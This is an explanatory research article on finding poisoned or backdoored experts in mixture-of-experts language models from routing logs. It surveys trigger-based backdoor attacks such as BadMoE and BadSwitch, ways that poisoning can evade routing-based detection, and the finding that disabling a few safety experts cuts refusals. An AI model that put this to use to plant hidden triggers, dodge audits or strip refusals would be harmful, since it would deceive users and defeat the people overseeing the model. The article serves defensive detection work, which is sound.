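# Finding poisoned experts in mixture-of-experts language models by analysing router behaviour

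## How a mixture-of-experts model selects experts, and what a routing log records

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, but only a few of them process any given token (a word or a fragment of one). A small network in each layer, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. This lets developers make a model larger without greatly increasing the computation needed to run it. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for any one token.

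The model selects experts separately for every token in every layer, so anyone who runs it can record the selections. Researchers have begun to compare these records across different kinds of query to find the experts that respond to harmful requests. The same comparison might find a poisoned expert, which someone has deliberately altered so that the model misbehaves when it uses that expert. How reliable the comparison is depends on the details of how the model selects experts.

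### One token through one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with several.

By the time a token reaches the router it is a vector x, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral) that encodes the token and something of its context. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W_g, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores, a step known as top-k selection, and turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the gate weights. Jiang and colleagues write the layer's output y as

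$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(x\cdot W_g))$$

where n is the number of experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)_i is its gate weight. TopK replaces every score outside the top k with minus infinity. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so those experts get a gate weight of exactly zero and the model never has to run them.

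For example, a router that selects k = 2 of a layer's four experts might give a token the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The layer then uses experts 1 and 3, which have the highest scores. Exponentiating those two scores gives 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 10.11, gives gate weights of 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 3. If, in a toy model whose vectors have only two entries, expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 4), the layer returns 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (2.92, 1.08). Experts 2 and 4 contribute nothing, so altering their parameters would not change this layer's output for this token.

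Models differ in how they convert scores to gate weights. OLMoE, a small, fully open model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024), applies softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting any, so the selected experts' gate weights add up to less than 1 (in the example, they would be 0.61 and 0.22). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, passes each score separately through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, then rescales the selected values to sum to 1 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A gate weight of 0.3 therefore means slightly different things in different models, and comparisons of gate weights are safest within a single model.

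Some layers have no learned selection. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 pick experts by a fixed hash of the token's number in the vocabulary (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Routing in those layers therefore reflects only which tokens occurred in the text, not their context.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token without any decision by the router. The layer adds their output to the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each mixture layer, alongside 256 routed experts of which the router selects 8. Developers hope that the shared expert will learn common knowledge so that the others can specialise, but they disagree about whether this works. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model that selects 4 of 32 routed experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs a shared one, and the shared version did slightly worse. They point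 out that sharing an expert cuts the possible combinations per layer from 35,960 to 4,495. Li (2026) notes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts. Kimi K3 has two in each layer, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run that model efficiently.

A shared expert processes every token, so its selection rate (the fraction of tokens in a dataset for which the layer uses it) is 100% on every dataset. Comparing selection rates therefore cannot reveal whether a shared expert has been altered.

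The routed experts have selection rates that vary, but training holds the variation down. Without some correction a router tends to settle on a few favourites. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with no correction, the first layer began by sending every token to a single expert, later took up a second, and left the others as "dead weights". Their remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the model's prediction error:

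$$L=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the routing probability that expert i receives over the batch. With four experts, one selected per token and P_i expressed as a share, the penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and 4 when every token goes to one expert with full probability. OLMoE's training multiplies the penalty by 0.01, which only mildly encourages even use, so the router can still favour some experts where that improves prediction.

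DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. The router adds a bias to each expert's score, and after each training step the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The router uses the bias only to select experts and computes the gate weights from the original scores. In the four-expert example, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.62, 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 2 has been underused and has a bias of 0.15, its total of 0.77 exceeds expert 3's 0.73, so the router sends the token to experts 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, with gate weights of 0.59 and 0.41.

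Balancing makes selection rates harder to interpret in two ways. First, it causes some of the differences between experts. In the example, the bias moved a token from expert 3 to expert 2 because of how busy the experts were, not because of the token's meaning. Second, balancing can hide a real difference, because it acts on averages over mixed text. Suppose harmful requests supply 1% of the training tokens and the target rate is 12.5%. An expert could handle half of the harmful tokens and 12.1% of the rest, and its overall rate would still be about 12.5%. Detecting the difference requires measuring the two kinds of text separately.

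OLMoE's measured selection rates show this pattern, though for subject matter rather than harm. On C4, a general web crawl, its experts are selected fairly evenly. On scientific papers from arXiv, one expert in the first layer handles nearly every token, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Mixtral's selection rates vary much less between subjects. Jiang and colleagues found very similar rates for physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy, with a marginal difference only for a synthetic mathematics dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers started all its experts as copies of one ordinary network, which would have limited how far they could diverge. If so, a method that relies on differences in selection rates may have far less signal to use in Mixtral than in OLMoE.

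It also matters whether training balances expert use across a whole batch or within each text. DeepSeek-V3 adjusts its biases on whole batches, which lets routing differ between texts, but it adds a very small penalty, weighted at 0.0001, for imbalance within a single text. A stronger within-text penalty would push the experts' selection rates towards equality on every query. Later fine-tuning may remove the balancing pressure altogether. OLMoE's developers tried fine-tuning for chat with and without the balancing loss and got a slightly better average score without it (57.7 against 57.1), so they released a chat model fine-tuned without it.

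### Experts trained together and experts from different contributors

In a model trained as a mixture from the start, expert numbers are arbitrary. Each layer has its own router and experts, and expert 5 in one layer has no tie to expert 5 in the next. The natural unit of analysis is therefore the layer-expert pair, meaning one expert in one layer. This also holds for a model whose developers made the experts by copying an ordinary network's feed-forward layers and then continued training, because the copies within a layer start out identical and nothing links copies that share a number across layers.

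To build a merged mixture, a developer instead takes several models that other people have already fine-tuned, say one for mathematics and one for code, extracts the feed-forward network from every layer of each, and installs these networks side by side as the experts of a new model. The developer then trains the new model further on data from the experts' specialities, mostly so that the routers learn which expert suits which token. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, also called FrankenMoE or MoErge. Developers can use Branch-Train-Mix, a method from Facebook AI Research, or the software package MergeKit to do it.

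In a merged mixture, an expert's number identifies its contributor. Expert 2 comes from the same contributor in every layer, so if that contributor tampered with the model, the alteration may run from the first layer to the last. The routers still decide independently in each layer, so a token can pass through the mathematics expert in one layer and the code expert in the next. But an investigator can pool the evidence for each contributor across all layers, and there are only as many suspects as contributors. In a natively trained mixture, somebody could have altered a single expert in a single layer, out of thousands of such layer-expert pairs, and the other layers might show no matching sign.

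### What a routing log contains

A routing log is the record, for every token and every layer, of which experts the router selected and with what scores. For one layer of the four-expert model it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Selected experts | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| How | 1 and 3 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| do | 1 and 2 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| locks | 3 and 4 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
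| work | 1 and 3 | 0.81 and 0.19 |

The router selected experts 1 and 3 for three of the four tokens each, so both have a selection rate of 75%. By that measure they are equally active, but their mean gate weights over the four tokens are 0.52 and 0.27, which suggests that expert 1 has about twice as much influence on the output.

Collecting a routing log requires little more than ordinary access to the running model. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) attached a hook to the router of each Mixtral layer. A hook is a few lines of code that copy out intermediate values. These hooks recorded the two experts selected for each token. Siddiky counted the selections for each prompt in a grid of 32 layers by 8 experts, then divided each layer's counts by their total to get each expert's share of all selections. In the table above,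 that share would be 37.5% for expert 1, whereas 75% is the share of tokens routed to it. Published figures use both conventions, which differ by a factor of two when k = 2. The study was small, with ten benign and ten harmful prompts in the routing comparison.

Neighbouring entries in a routing log are correlated. In layer 15 of Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues found that consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert between 24% and 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 12.5% under random assignment. A thousand tokens from one long answer therefore hold less information than a thousand tokens from many separate queries.

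A routing log can cover two stages of a conversation. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt before writing anything. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token passes through the routers in turn. The prefill log depends on the query and any instructions the operator placed before it, while the generation log also depends on the answer. If a model refuses one request and complies with another, the generation logs will differ partly because the answers contain different words. This effect is probably strongest in the later layers, where Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's routing follows the token the model is about to produce more closely than the token it has just read. An analyst who mixes the two stages cannot tell whether a routing pattern is a response to the request or a result of the wording of the reply.

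### Who can obtain one

Anyone with a model's weights and the hardware to run it can record everything described above. For open models, that includes outside researchers and whoever assembles a merged mixture. Only the provider can do this for a closed model. An ordinary customer who sends prompts through a programming interface (API) sees only the replies.

Providers already collect part of this information to run their models efficiently. DeepSeek-AI gathers statistics on expert load from its live service and uses them to place extra copies of the busiest experts on its machines, adjusting the placement about every ten minutes. It also runs prefill and generation on separate groups of machines, so data from the two stages is easy to keep separate. But the load statistics pool all users' traffic, so they would have to be broken down by type of query before anyone could use them to look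 for harm.

Regulators could in principle get an intermediate view. In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that providers show auditors how much work each expert did during prefill, but withhold the prompts, the answers and the model's internal states. They measure this work by counting the threads the graphics processor launches for each expert. This count rises linearly with the number of tokens routed to the expert, which they confirmed by recording both while running OLMoE. The resulting log is coarser, with one total per expert, layer and request, and it omits the order of the tokens and the gate weights.

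### How many pairs there are to search

The number of experts to search has grown quickly. *SLEM* (2026), a study of merging experts, confirms that all 16 of OLMoE's layers are mixture layers, and *GLM-5* (2026) gives the figures for a 744-billion-parameter open model released in February 2026. The counts below exclude shared experts, and the last column shows how often each expert would be selected if all were used equally.

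| Model | Mixture layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Layer-expert pairs | Even selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58 | 256 | 8 | 14,848 | 3.1% |
| GLM-5 | 75 | 256 | 8 | 19,200 | 3.1% |

Each layer of Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts, and the router selects 16 of them for each token. If selection were even, each expert would be chosen for about 1.8% of tokens. A single expert holds a tiny share of such a model's parameters. *LongStraw* (2026) calculates that one expert in a GLM configuration with the same dimensions as GLM-5 has 37.7 million parameters, about 0.005% of the total.

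False positives also increase with the number of pairs. A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean pairs would flag two or three in Mixtral and 192 in GLM-5. Each expert in the larger models also handles a smaller share of the tokens, so an analyst needs more text to estimate its selection rate with the same relative precision. Most published work on harmful queries uses models near the top of the table.

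Someone who suspects tampering can run harmful and harmless queries through a model, log the two sets separately, and look for experts whose selection rates or gate weights differ between them. This comparison might expose an expert that was tampered with.

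## What counts as a poisoned expert

An expert can stand out in a routing log although nobody has tampered with it, and an expert that somebody has tampered with can look ordinary. The definition of a poisoned expert therefore cannot rest on routing. An expert is poisoned if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone changed its weights.
2. They did so to make the model misbehave.
3. The misbehaviour depends on the model using that expert.

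The first condition excludes tampering elsewhere in the model. An operator could make a model unsafe by suppressing some experts while it runs, or by altering a router so that it stops selecting them. Every expert would still be clean, so replacing one would not help.

The intent condition is the hardest to check, because the weights don't show why someone changed them. In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared poisoned models and harmlessly fine-tuned ones with a trusted original. The comparison identified the two poisoned experts, but harmless fine-tuning had changed the weights by about as much, with a median ratio of 1.001 between the two sizes of change. Investigators usually have to infer intent from the expert's behaviour or origin. They can repair the model without knowing the intent, but it affects whether they should trust the contributor's other work.

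Wang and colleagues tested the dependence condition directly. They planted a hidden behaviour in two experts in one layer of Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter open model. A trigger, meaning a particular word or phrase in the prompt, switched the behaviour on in at least 196 of 200 prompts in each model. When they gave the two experts back their original weights, or set the experts' outputs to zero, the count fell to 0 of 200. Doing the same to other experts changed almost nothing. They also forced the model to use the altered experts on prompts without the trigger, and the planted response never appeared. So the misbehaviour requires the expert, but using the expert does not always produce the misbehaviour. (Terms vary in this literature: Wang and colleagues call an altered expert "infected" and apply "poisoned" only to training data.)

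### Innocent look-alikes

A safety expert is one that the model relies on to refuse harmful requests. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that ordinary models appear to select certain experts more often on harmful prompts than on benign ones, and that forcing or suppressing these experts gives some control over the model's behaviour. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that preventing the routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from selecting just 12 such experts cut the refusal rate on harmful queries by 22%.

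A poisoned expert and an expert involved in refusals may be equally active on harmful queries, but removing them would have opposite effects on safety. Someone who deleted the most active expert to make the model safer might remove its ability to refuse instead. This is a realistic danger, since *SafeStart* (2026) cites seven studies for the finding that removing or steering a few components linked to refusal can stop a model from refusing.

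A topic expert is one that the router selects often because of the query's subject. Requests for help with explosives involve chemistry and requests for malware involve code, so an expert that handles chemistry or code will process many of their tokens. The router should select it just as often on harmless questions about the same subject. How often an expert is selected can vary greatly with the type of text. Wang and colleagues found one OLMoE expert that the router selected for 4.5% of tokens on general instructions, which ranked it 55th of the 64 in its layer. On a set of conversations to be summarised, the router selected it for 72% of tokens, the highest share in the layer.

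Careless fine-tuning can also leave an expert unsafe without anyone intending it. Kim and colleagues point out that many fine-tuned models on public sites are unsafe because their developers started from base models without safety training. Harmfulness also varied among their own clean experts, to which nobody had added harmful data. They scored each expert by the percentage of its answers to 520 harmful queries that a classifier judged harmful. A Qwen model fine-tuned for mathematics scored 0.38, while one fine-tuned for commonsense reasoning scored 7.69. Unintentionally unsafe experts can be as dangerous to a mixture's users as poisoned ones, so finding them is useful even when the search was for poisoning.

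### Three kinds of poisoning and the routing they predict

Some poisoned experts attract the tokens of harmful answers. Kim and colleagues built one for a merged mixture. When the model answers a harmful query, the routers tend to send this expert more of the tokens, so its selection rate on harmful queries should be higher than a clean expert's. Because the expert attracts the answer's tokens, the increase should appear mainly in the generation log, and a prefill log of the same queries might look normal.

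Other poisoned experts are rarely used until a trigger appears. Wang and colleagues planted their hidden behaviour in experts that the model seldom used on the task in question. Without the trigger, the router should select such an expert equally rarely for harmful and harmless queries. The trigger raises the expert's use, but an investigator who does not know the trigger cannot measure this increase.

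An attacker can also alter an expert in place, so that it misbehaves on tokens the router already sends to it. For example, *RASET* (2026) tunes safety-critical experts with a method that does not depend on the router. For the same text, altering an expert cannot change routing in its own layer or earlier ones, because a router scores each token before any expert in its layer processes it. Later layers receive the altered output, so their selections could shift a little. Routing could also change during generation, once the model starts to write different words.

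The table below gives invented selection rates for a model that would select each expert 12.5% of the time if it used them all equally. The harm contrast is the difference between an expert's selection rates on harmful and harmless queries. The reference model is a version of the model that the investigator believes is clean.

| Expert | Harmless queries | Harmful queries | Harm contrast | Harmful queries, reference model |
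|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned to attract harmful answers | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 12% |
| Poisoned, idle until a trigger appears | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 2% |
| Safety expert poisoned in place | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |
| Clean safety expert | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |
| Clean topic expert | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |

Ranking these experts by harm contrast puts the one that attracts harmful answers first, but ties one poisoned expert with two clean ones. Comparing them with the reference model clears the two clean experts, but also the expert poisoned in place and the idle one. Only the expert that attracts harmful answers fails both checks.

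Poisoning that leaves no trace in routing may still show up in behaviour. Wang and colleagues adapted BadEdit, an older method for editing ordinary language models, to change every routed expert in one layer while leaving the router alone. In Mixtral, the trigger then produced the planted answer for 92% of news items, but accuracy on items without the trigger was 32%, compared with 92% for a clean model. Anyone who tested the model on ordinary news would have noticed the drop. In DeepSeek-MoE, accuracy stayed at 90%, but the trigger worked only 41% of the time. The edit was crude, and a more selective one might do less damage.

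### How a poisoned expert could reach a user

Kim and colleagues study an attacker who fine-tunes a model for a speciality, poisons it and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face with claims of good performance. A developer assembling a merged mixture then adopts it as an expert. The attacker has no part in the merging and does not know how the developer will design the routers.

Testing a poisoned model on its speciality would not reveal the poisoning. In the study's main comparison, all six poisoned mathematics models scored within one percentage point of their clean counterparts on a mathematics benchmark. A developer could detect the poisoning by testing each model alone on harmful queries, because all six gave harmful answers to more than 96% of them. However, Kim and colleagues note that a developer who rejected every unsafe model would lose some very capable ones, and that repeating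 safety training on all the experts is expensive.

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a complete mixture-of-experts model, tampers with it and republishes it as an improved version. Users then run this copy with ordinary software that the attacker does not control. Wang and colleagues think the threat is realistic and cite earlier work that found a probable backdoor in a model on Hugging Face. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on.

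An investigator can often compare the suspect model with the original, which may still be available. Their checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, would immediately show that the two copies differ. Any legitimate fine-tuning would also change the checksum, so a mismatch only justifies a closer look. A newly merged mixture has no earlier clean version to compare it with.

The company that runs the model could also be the attacker. In that case it controls the software and any routing logs as well as the weights.

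### BadSwitch

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an attack called BadSwitch that does not fit the definition neatly. In its hypothetical example, a company whose assistant helps people write reviews secretly sells a "reputation management" service, in which hidden triggers make the assistant write unduly positive or negative reviews.

BadSwitch confines any input that contains the trigger to a chosen group of experts in each layer, while other inputs can use every expert. In DeepSeek-MoE the group has 18 of the 64 routed experts, and the model selects 6 per token. If the model used the group evenly, each member would process a third of the tokens in a triggered input, compared with about 9% if it used all 64 evenly. The other 46 experts would process none. This pattern would be obvious in a log of triggered inputs but would not appear in a log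 of ordinary ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on DeepSeek-MoE, QwenMoE and Switch Transformer, an older Google model with 8 experts per layer, and put triggers in half the training examples. The trigger produced the intended output in 90% to 100% of cases on two classification tasks and in 53% to 100% on two writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract that their attack had the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs among those they compared, but the detailed results are less consistent. On long-form question answering with QwenMoE, this accuracy fell from 100% to 59%, while a rival attack kept it at 94%.

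They also argue that routing is so dynamic and opaque that identifying the poisoned experts is "extremely difficult", but their experiments do not establish this. They tried two defences, a filter that detects odd words in the prompt and further training on clean data. On news classification with Switch Transformer, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.5% to 94% with the filter and to 93% with the further training. Neither defence involves examining routing, so the results provide little evidence about whether the experts could be identified from a routing log.

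According to Wang and colleagues, BadSwitch requires control of the routing while the model is running. They tested an adapted version without that control on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, and the trigger worked in 0% to 15.7% of cases. In DeepSeek-MoE it worked on 9% of film reviews, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 100%. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own attack and had to adapt it, so their exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is very large.

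If this is right, the harm comes partly from the software that routes tokens to experts. Someone who downloaded the altered weights and ran them normally would face a much smaller risk from the trigger than the review company's customers, who would be exposed to the full attack because the company's software could enforce the routing.

It is also unclear whether the misbehaviour depends on the chosen experts. In one test on Switch Transformer, Zhao and colleagues let triggered inputs use all eight experts, which amounts to ordinary routing. The trigger still worked 87% of the time, compared with 90% when they confined it to three experts per layer. Confinement added little in that model, and training may have spread the behaviour across all the experts. Restoring the original weights of the chosen experts, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs, would help settle this. Even if the behaviour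 does depend on the chosen experts, there can be many of them. In DeepSeek-MoE, choosing 18 experts in each of the 27 mixture layers gives 486 layer-expert pairs, more than a quarter of the total.

BadSwitch also shows why the definition needs the intent condition. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could use the same technique to watermark its own model. The company would plant a secret trigger, and if that trigger later produced the expected output in a competitor's product, that would be evidence of theft. The company would have deliberately changed the weights to create a hidden behaviour, but its purpose would be to identify the model. The watermarked experts are therefore not poisoned, although their routing could look the same as in an attack.

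### An expert that is harmful alone but not in the mixture

Some experts are dangerous alone but have almost no effect once a developer merges them with others. Kim and colleagues made one as a point of comparison for their own attack, by training a Llama mathematics model to prefer harmful answers. Its harmfulness score was 96.73. They then combined it with three clean experts under four routing arrangements:

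| Routing | Score with four clean experts | Score with the poisoned mathematics expert |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts per token | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two experts per token, routers trained without load balancing | 0.58 | 21.92 |
| One expert per token, chosen by sampling | 0 | 25.96 |
| All four experts for every token | 0.19 | 13.85 |

In the standard arrangement, with two experts per token, the poisoned expert added one harmful answer in 520. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for this small increase. The routers were trained only on ordinary tasks, so they were not specifically trained to send harmful queries to the mathematics expert. When they did select it, the output of the clean expert beside it diluted its effect.

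The poisoned expert had the same weights in all four mixtures. It makes more sense to call an expert poisoned if it causes harm when the model uses it enough to noticeably affect the output. By that definition, this expert is poisoned in every mixture, just as an expert with a trigger is poisoned even when the trigger is absent. If the definition instead required visible harm in the mixture as built, the expert would count as clean in the first mixture and poisoned in the other three, and a developer could change its status just by retraining the routers.

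A mixture can therefore pass a test on harmful queries and still contain a poisoned expert. A developer might measure a harmfulness score below 1, release the model, and later retrain the routers to select one expert per token because that takes less compute. On these figures, the new version would give harmful answers to about a quarter of harmful queries.

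## Scoring experts by how they respond to harmful queries

To find the experts that respond to harmful queries, an investigator calculates a score for every layer-expert pair from the routing log and ranks the pairs by it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one set of harmful queries and one set of benign queries.
2. Run both sets through the model and log their routing separately.
3. Score every layer-expert pair.
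4. Rank the pairs by score.
5. Repeat the ranking on different samples of the queries, and keep the pairs that stay near the top.

Researchers differ mainly in how they score the pairs, and two reasonable scoring methods can rank different experts first on the same log.

### The scores

The simplest score is the selection rate on harmful queries. For expert i in layer ℓ and a set of queries D, the selection rate is

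$$p_{\ell,i}(D)=\frac{A_{\ell,i}(D)}{N(D)}$$

where A is the number of tokens for which the router selects the expert and N is the total number of tokens in the set. This formula pools the tokens of all the queries, so long queries count for more. Suppose the router selects an expert for 90 of the 900 tokens in one query and for 50 of the 100 tokens in another. The pooled rate is 14%, but the average of the two queries' own rates is 30%.

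The mean gate weight also takes account of how much the expert contributes when the model uses it:

$$w_{\ell,i}(D)=\frac{1}{N(D)}\sum_{t\in D} g_{\ell,i}(t)$$

Here g is the expert's gate weight for token t, and g is zero if the router does not select the expert. This score can therefore reveal an expert that the router selects equally often on both sets but weights more heavily on harmful queries.

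Either measure can be high on harmful queries just because the expert is busy on everything. Subtracting the benign value corrects for this and gives the harm contrast:

$$\Delta_{\ell,i}=p_{\ell,i}(\text{harmful})-p_{\ell,i}(\text{benign})$$

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, use a difference of this kind between two sets of text and call it the risk difference, a term from medical statistics. *RASET* uses a weighted version, which subtracts only part of the benign value:

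$$S_{\ell,i}=p_{\ell,i}(\text{harmful})-\lambda\,p_{\ell,i}(\text{benign})$$

The formula uses selection rates for simplicity, but *RASET* applies it to mean gate weights, with λ set to 0.5. The score is the difference between the two rates when λ is 1, and just the selection rate on harmful queries when λ is 0.

An investigator can also divide the two rates:

$$R_{\ell,i}=\frac{p_{\ell,i}(\text{harmful})}{p_{\ell,i}(\text{benign})}$$

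Gradient-based importance measures something else, namely how sensitive the model's predictions are to the router's scoring of an expert. The investigator runs some text through the model and calculates the loss L, which is the model's error in predicting each next token. Calculus then gives the amount by which L would change if each number in the router's matrix changed slightly. Siddiky averages the sizes of these changes over the d numbers that produce one expert's score:

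$$\Gamma_{\ell,i}(D)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L(D)}{\partial W^{(\ell)}_{j,i}}\right|$$

The loss measures how well the model predicts the whole text, so an expert can score highly because it helps with grammar or common words. The score also misses experts that the router never selects. In a model that routes like Mixtral, a very small change to the router leaves an unselected expert's gate weight at zero, so these experts get a gradient score of zero.

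### A worked example

Suppose an investigator logs 10,000 harmful tokens and 10,000 benign ones. The router selects expert A for 4,000 harmful tokens and 3,800 benign ones, expert B for 900 and 300, and expert C for 30 and 5. The weighted difference below uses λ = 0.5, and both differences are in percentage points.

| Expert | Harmful rate | Benign rate | Difference | Weighted difference | Ratio |
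|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **40%** | 38% | 2 | **21** | 1.05 |
| B | 9% | 3% | **6** | 7.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.275 | **6** |

Expert A has by far the highest selection rate on harmful queries, but the router selects it almost as often on benign ones, so it probably does general work. B ranks first by plain difference because it processes 600 more tokens on the harmful set than on the benign set, compared with 200 more for A and 25 more for C. C ranks first by ratio because its use is the most specific to harmful text. Of the tokens the router sent to C, 86% came from the harmful set, compared with 75% for B and 51% for A.

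The weighted difference still puts A first, although the point of subtracting the benign rate is to filter out experts like A. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$p_{\text{harmful}}-\lambda\,p_{\text{benign}}=\lambda\,(p_{\text{harmful}}-p_{\text{benign}})+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{harmful}}$$

With λ = 0.5, the score is the average of the plain difference and the raw harmful rate. A scores 21 (the average of 2 and 40) and B scores 7.5 (the average of 6 and 9), so A ranks higher because it is used often, even though its difference is smaller. B overtakes A only if λ is above about 0.89.

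*RASET* interprets a high weighted score as a sign that an expert is dormant on benign queries, but when λ is 0.5, an expert can score highly without being dormant. How much this matters depends on how evenly the model uses its experts on benign text. If every expert had the same benign rate, subtracting half of it would give the same ranking as subtracting all of it. If the router selects a few experts much more often than the rest, whatever the query, those experts will tend to rank near the top.

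The ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can depend on a handful of tokens. Five more benign tokens for expert C would halve its ratio from 6 to 3, level with B, and with no benign tokens its ratio would be infinite. Fayyaz and colleagues rejected the odds ratio, a similar measure, because 50 selections against 1 gives a large ratio even though both counts are low and may be noise. One remedy is to add a constant to every count before dividing. Adding 50 gives ratios of 1.05 for A, 2.71 for B and 1.45 for C, which puts B first.

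The plain difference seems the best default, but it also favours experts the router selects often. If the router selected a fourth expert for 4,700 harmful tokens and 4,000 benign ones, its difference of 7 points would exceed B's 6, although its use rose by less than a fifth and B's tripled. An expert used as rarely as C can never have a large difference, which is a serious problem if the poisoned expert is one the router seldom selects. Scores based on the experts' outputs would not solve this. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* notes that rarely selected experts produce few or no outputs to average, so estimates from them are unreliable.

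### Whether the ranking survives resampling

A ranking from one set of queries may depend on only a few of them. Expert C's 30 harmful tokens could all come from a single long query. C's harmful rate would then be zero in any sample without that query. Scoring the experts on several samples would reveal this problem. Each sample should consist of whole queries, because tokens from the same query are correlated and sampling tokens at random would make the scores look more stable than they are.

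*SAFEx* makes this check part of its selection method, which it adapts from a statistical technique called stability selection. The method draws K samples of queries from a larger pool and ranks the experts by selection rate in each one. It then keeps only the experts that are among the top N in every sample:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\text{Top-}N\big(p(X^{(k)})\big)$$

where X^(k) is the k-th sample. This is a strict rule. Suppose there are ten samples and an expert has a 90% chance of making the list in each. If the samples are independent, it has only a 35% chance of making all ten lists. An expert with a 99% chance each time has a 90% chance of surviving. The rule therefore discards many borderline experts, some of which may be relevant. A looser version could keep experts that make the list in, say, eight samples out of ten.

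Resampling made a large difference in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only model for which *SAFEx* reports results with and without it. With resampling, the method picked the 12 experts mentioned earlier, and disabling them cut the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, from 93.6% to 71.6%. Without resampling, the method picked 15 experts, but disabling them only cut the refusal rate to 86.6%. Disabling the 15 experts had a smaller effect than disabling the 12, which suggests that the 22-point fall was not just the result of general damage to the model.

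But an expert can have a stable score without responding to harm. Expert A would top a ranking by raw selection rate in almost every sample, because the router selects it often whatever the query. Resampling also cannot correct a bias that all the samples share. If the harmful queries include much more chemistry than the benign ones, a chemistry expert will score highly in every sample, and only a comparison between matched queries would reveal the mistake.

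As a further check, the investigator can shuffle the "harmful" and "benign" labels among the queries and score the experts again. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. With thousands of layer-expert pairs, the largest chance difference may be big, so the investigator should compare the top real score with the top score from each shuffle.

### What the studies compared

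*SAFEx*, Fayyaz and colleagues and Siddiky all scored experts in publicly released models that were not known to be poisoned. Their results can therefore show whether these scores find experts that affect refusals, but not whether the scores would find a poisoned expert.

*SAFEx*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers four models and three sets of requests. One set contains harmful requests from existing benchmarks, spread evenly over categories such as fraud and illegal activities. Another contains the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, meaning that they are worded to get past the model's refusals. The last contains benign requests. After finding the stable top experts for each set, the method defines two groups:

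- The detection group contains experts on the lists for both the plain and the jailbroken requests. Both sets are harmful, so these experts may help to recognise harmful content.
- The response-control group contains experts on the list for the plain requests but not on the one for the jailbroken requests. The model refuses plain requests more often, so these experts may help to produce refusals.

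Neither definition uses the benign list, so Expert A would join the detection group if it were as active on jailbreaks as on everything else. This is less of a problem for the response-control group, because an expert that is always active would appear on both lists and drop out. However, the counts include tokens from the model's answers, and the model refuses one set more often than the other, so some experts in the response-control group may just process the usual wording of a refusal.

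Fayyaz and colleagues (ICLR 2026) took harmful questions from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled for safety. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the dataset's unsafe answer and once with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." They then calculated each expert's risk difference using only the answer's tokens. Experts with positive scores are more active on refusals, and those with negative scores are more active on harmful answers.

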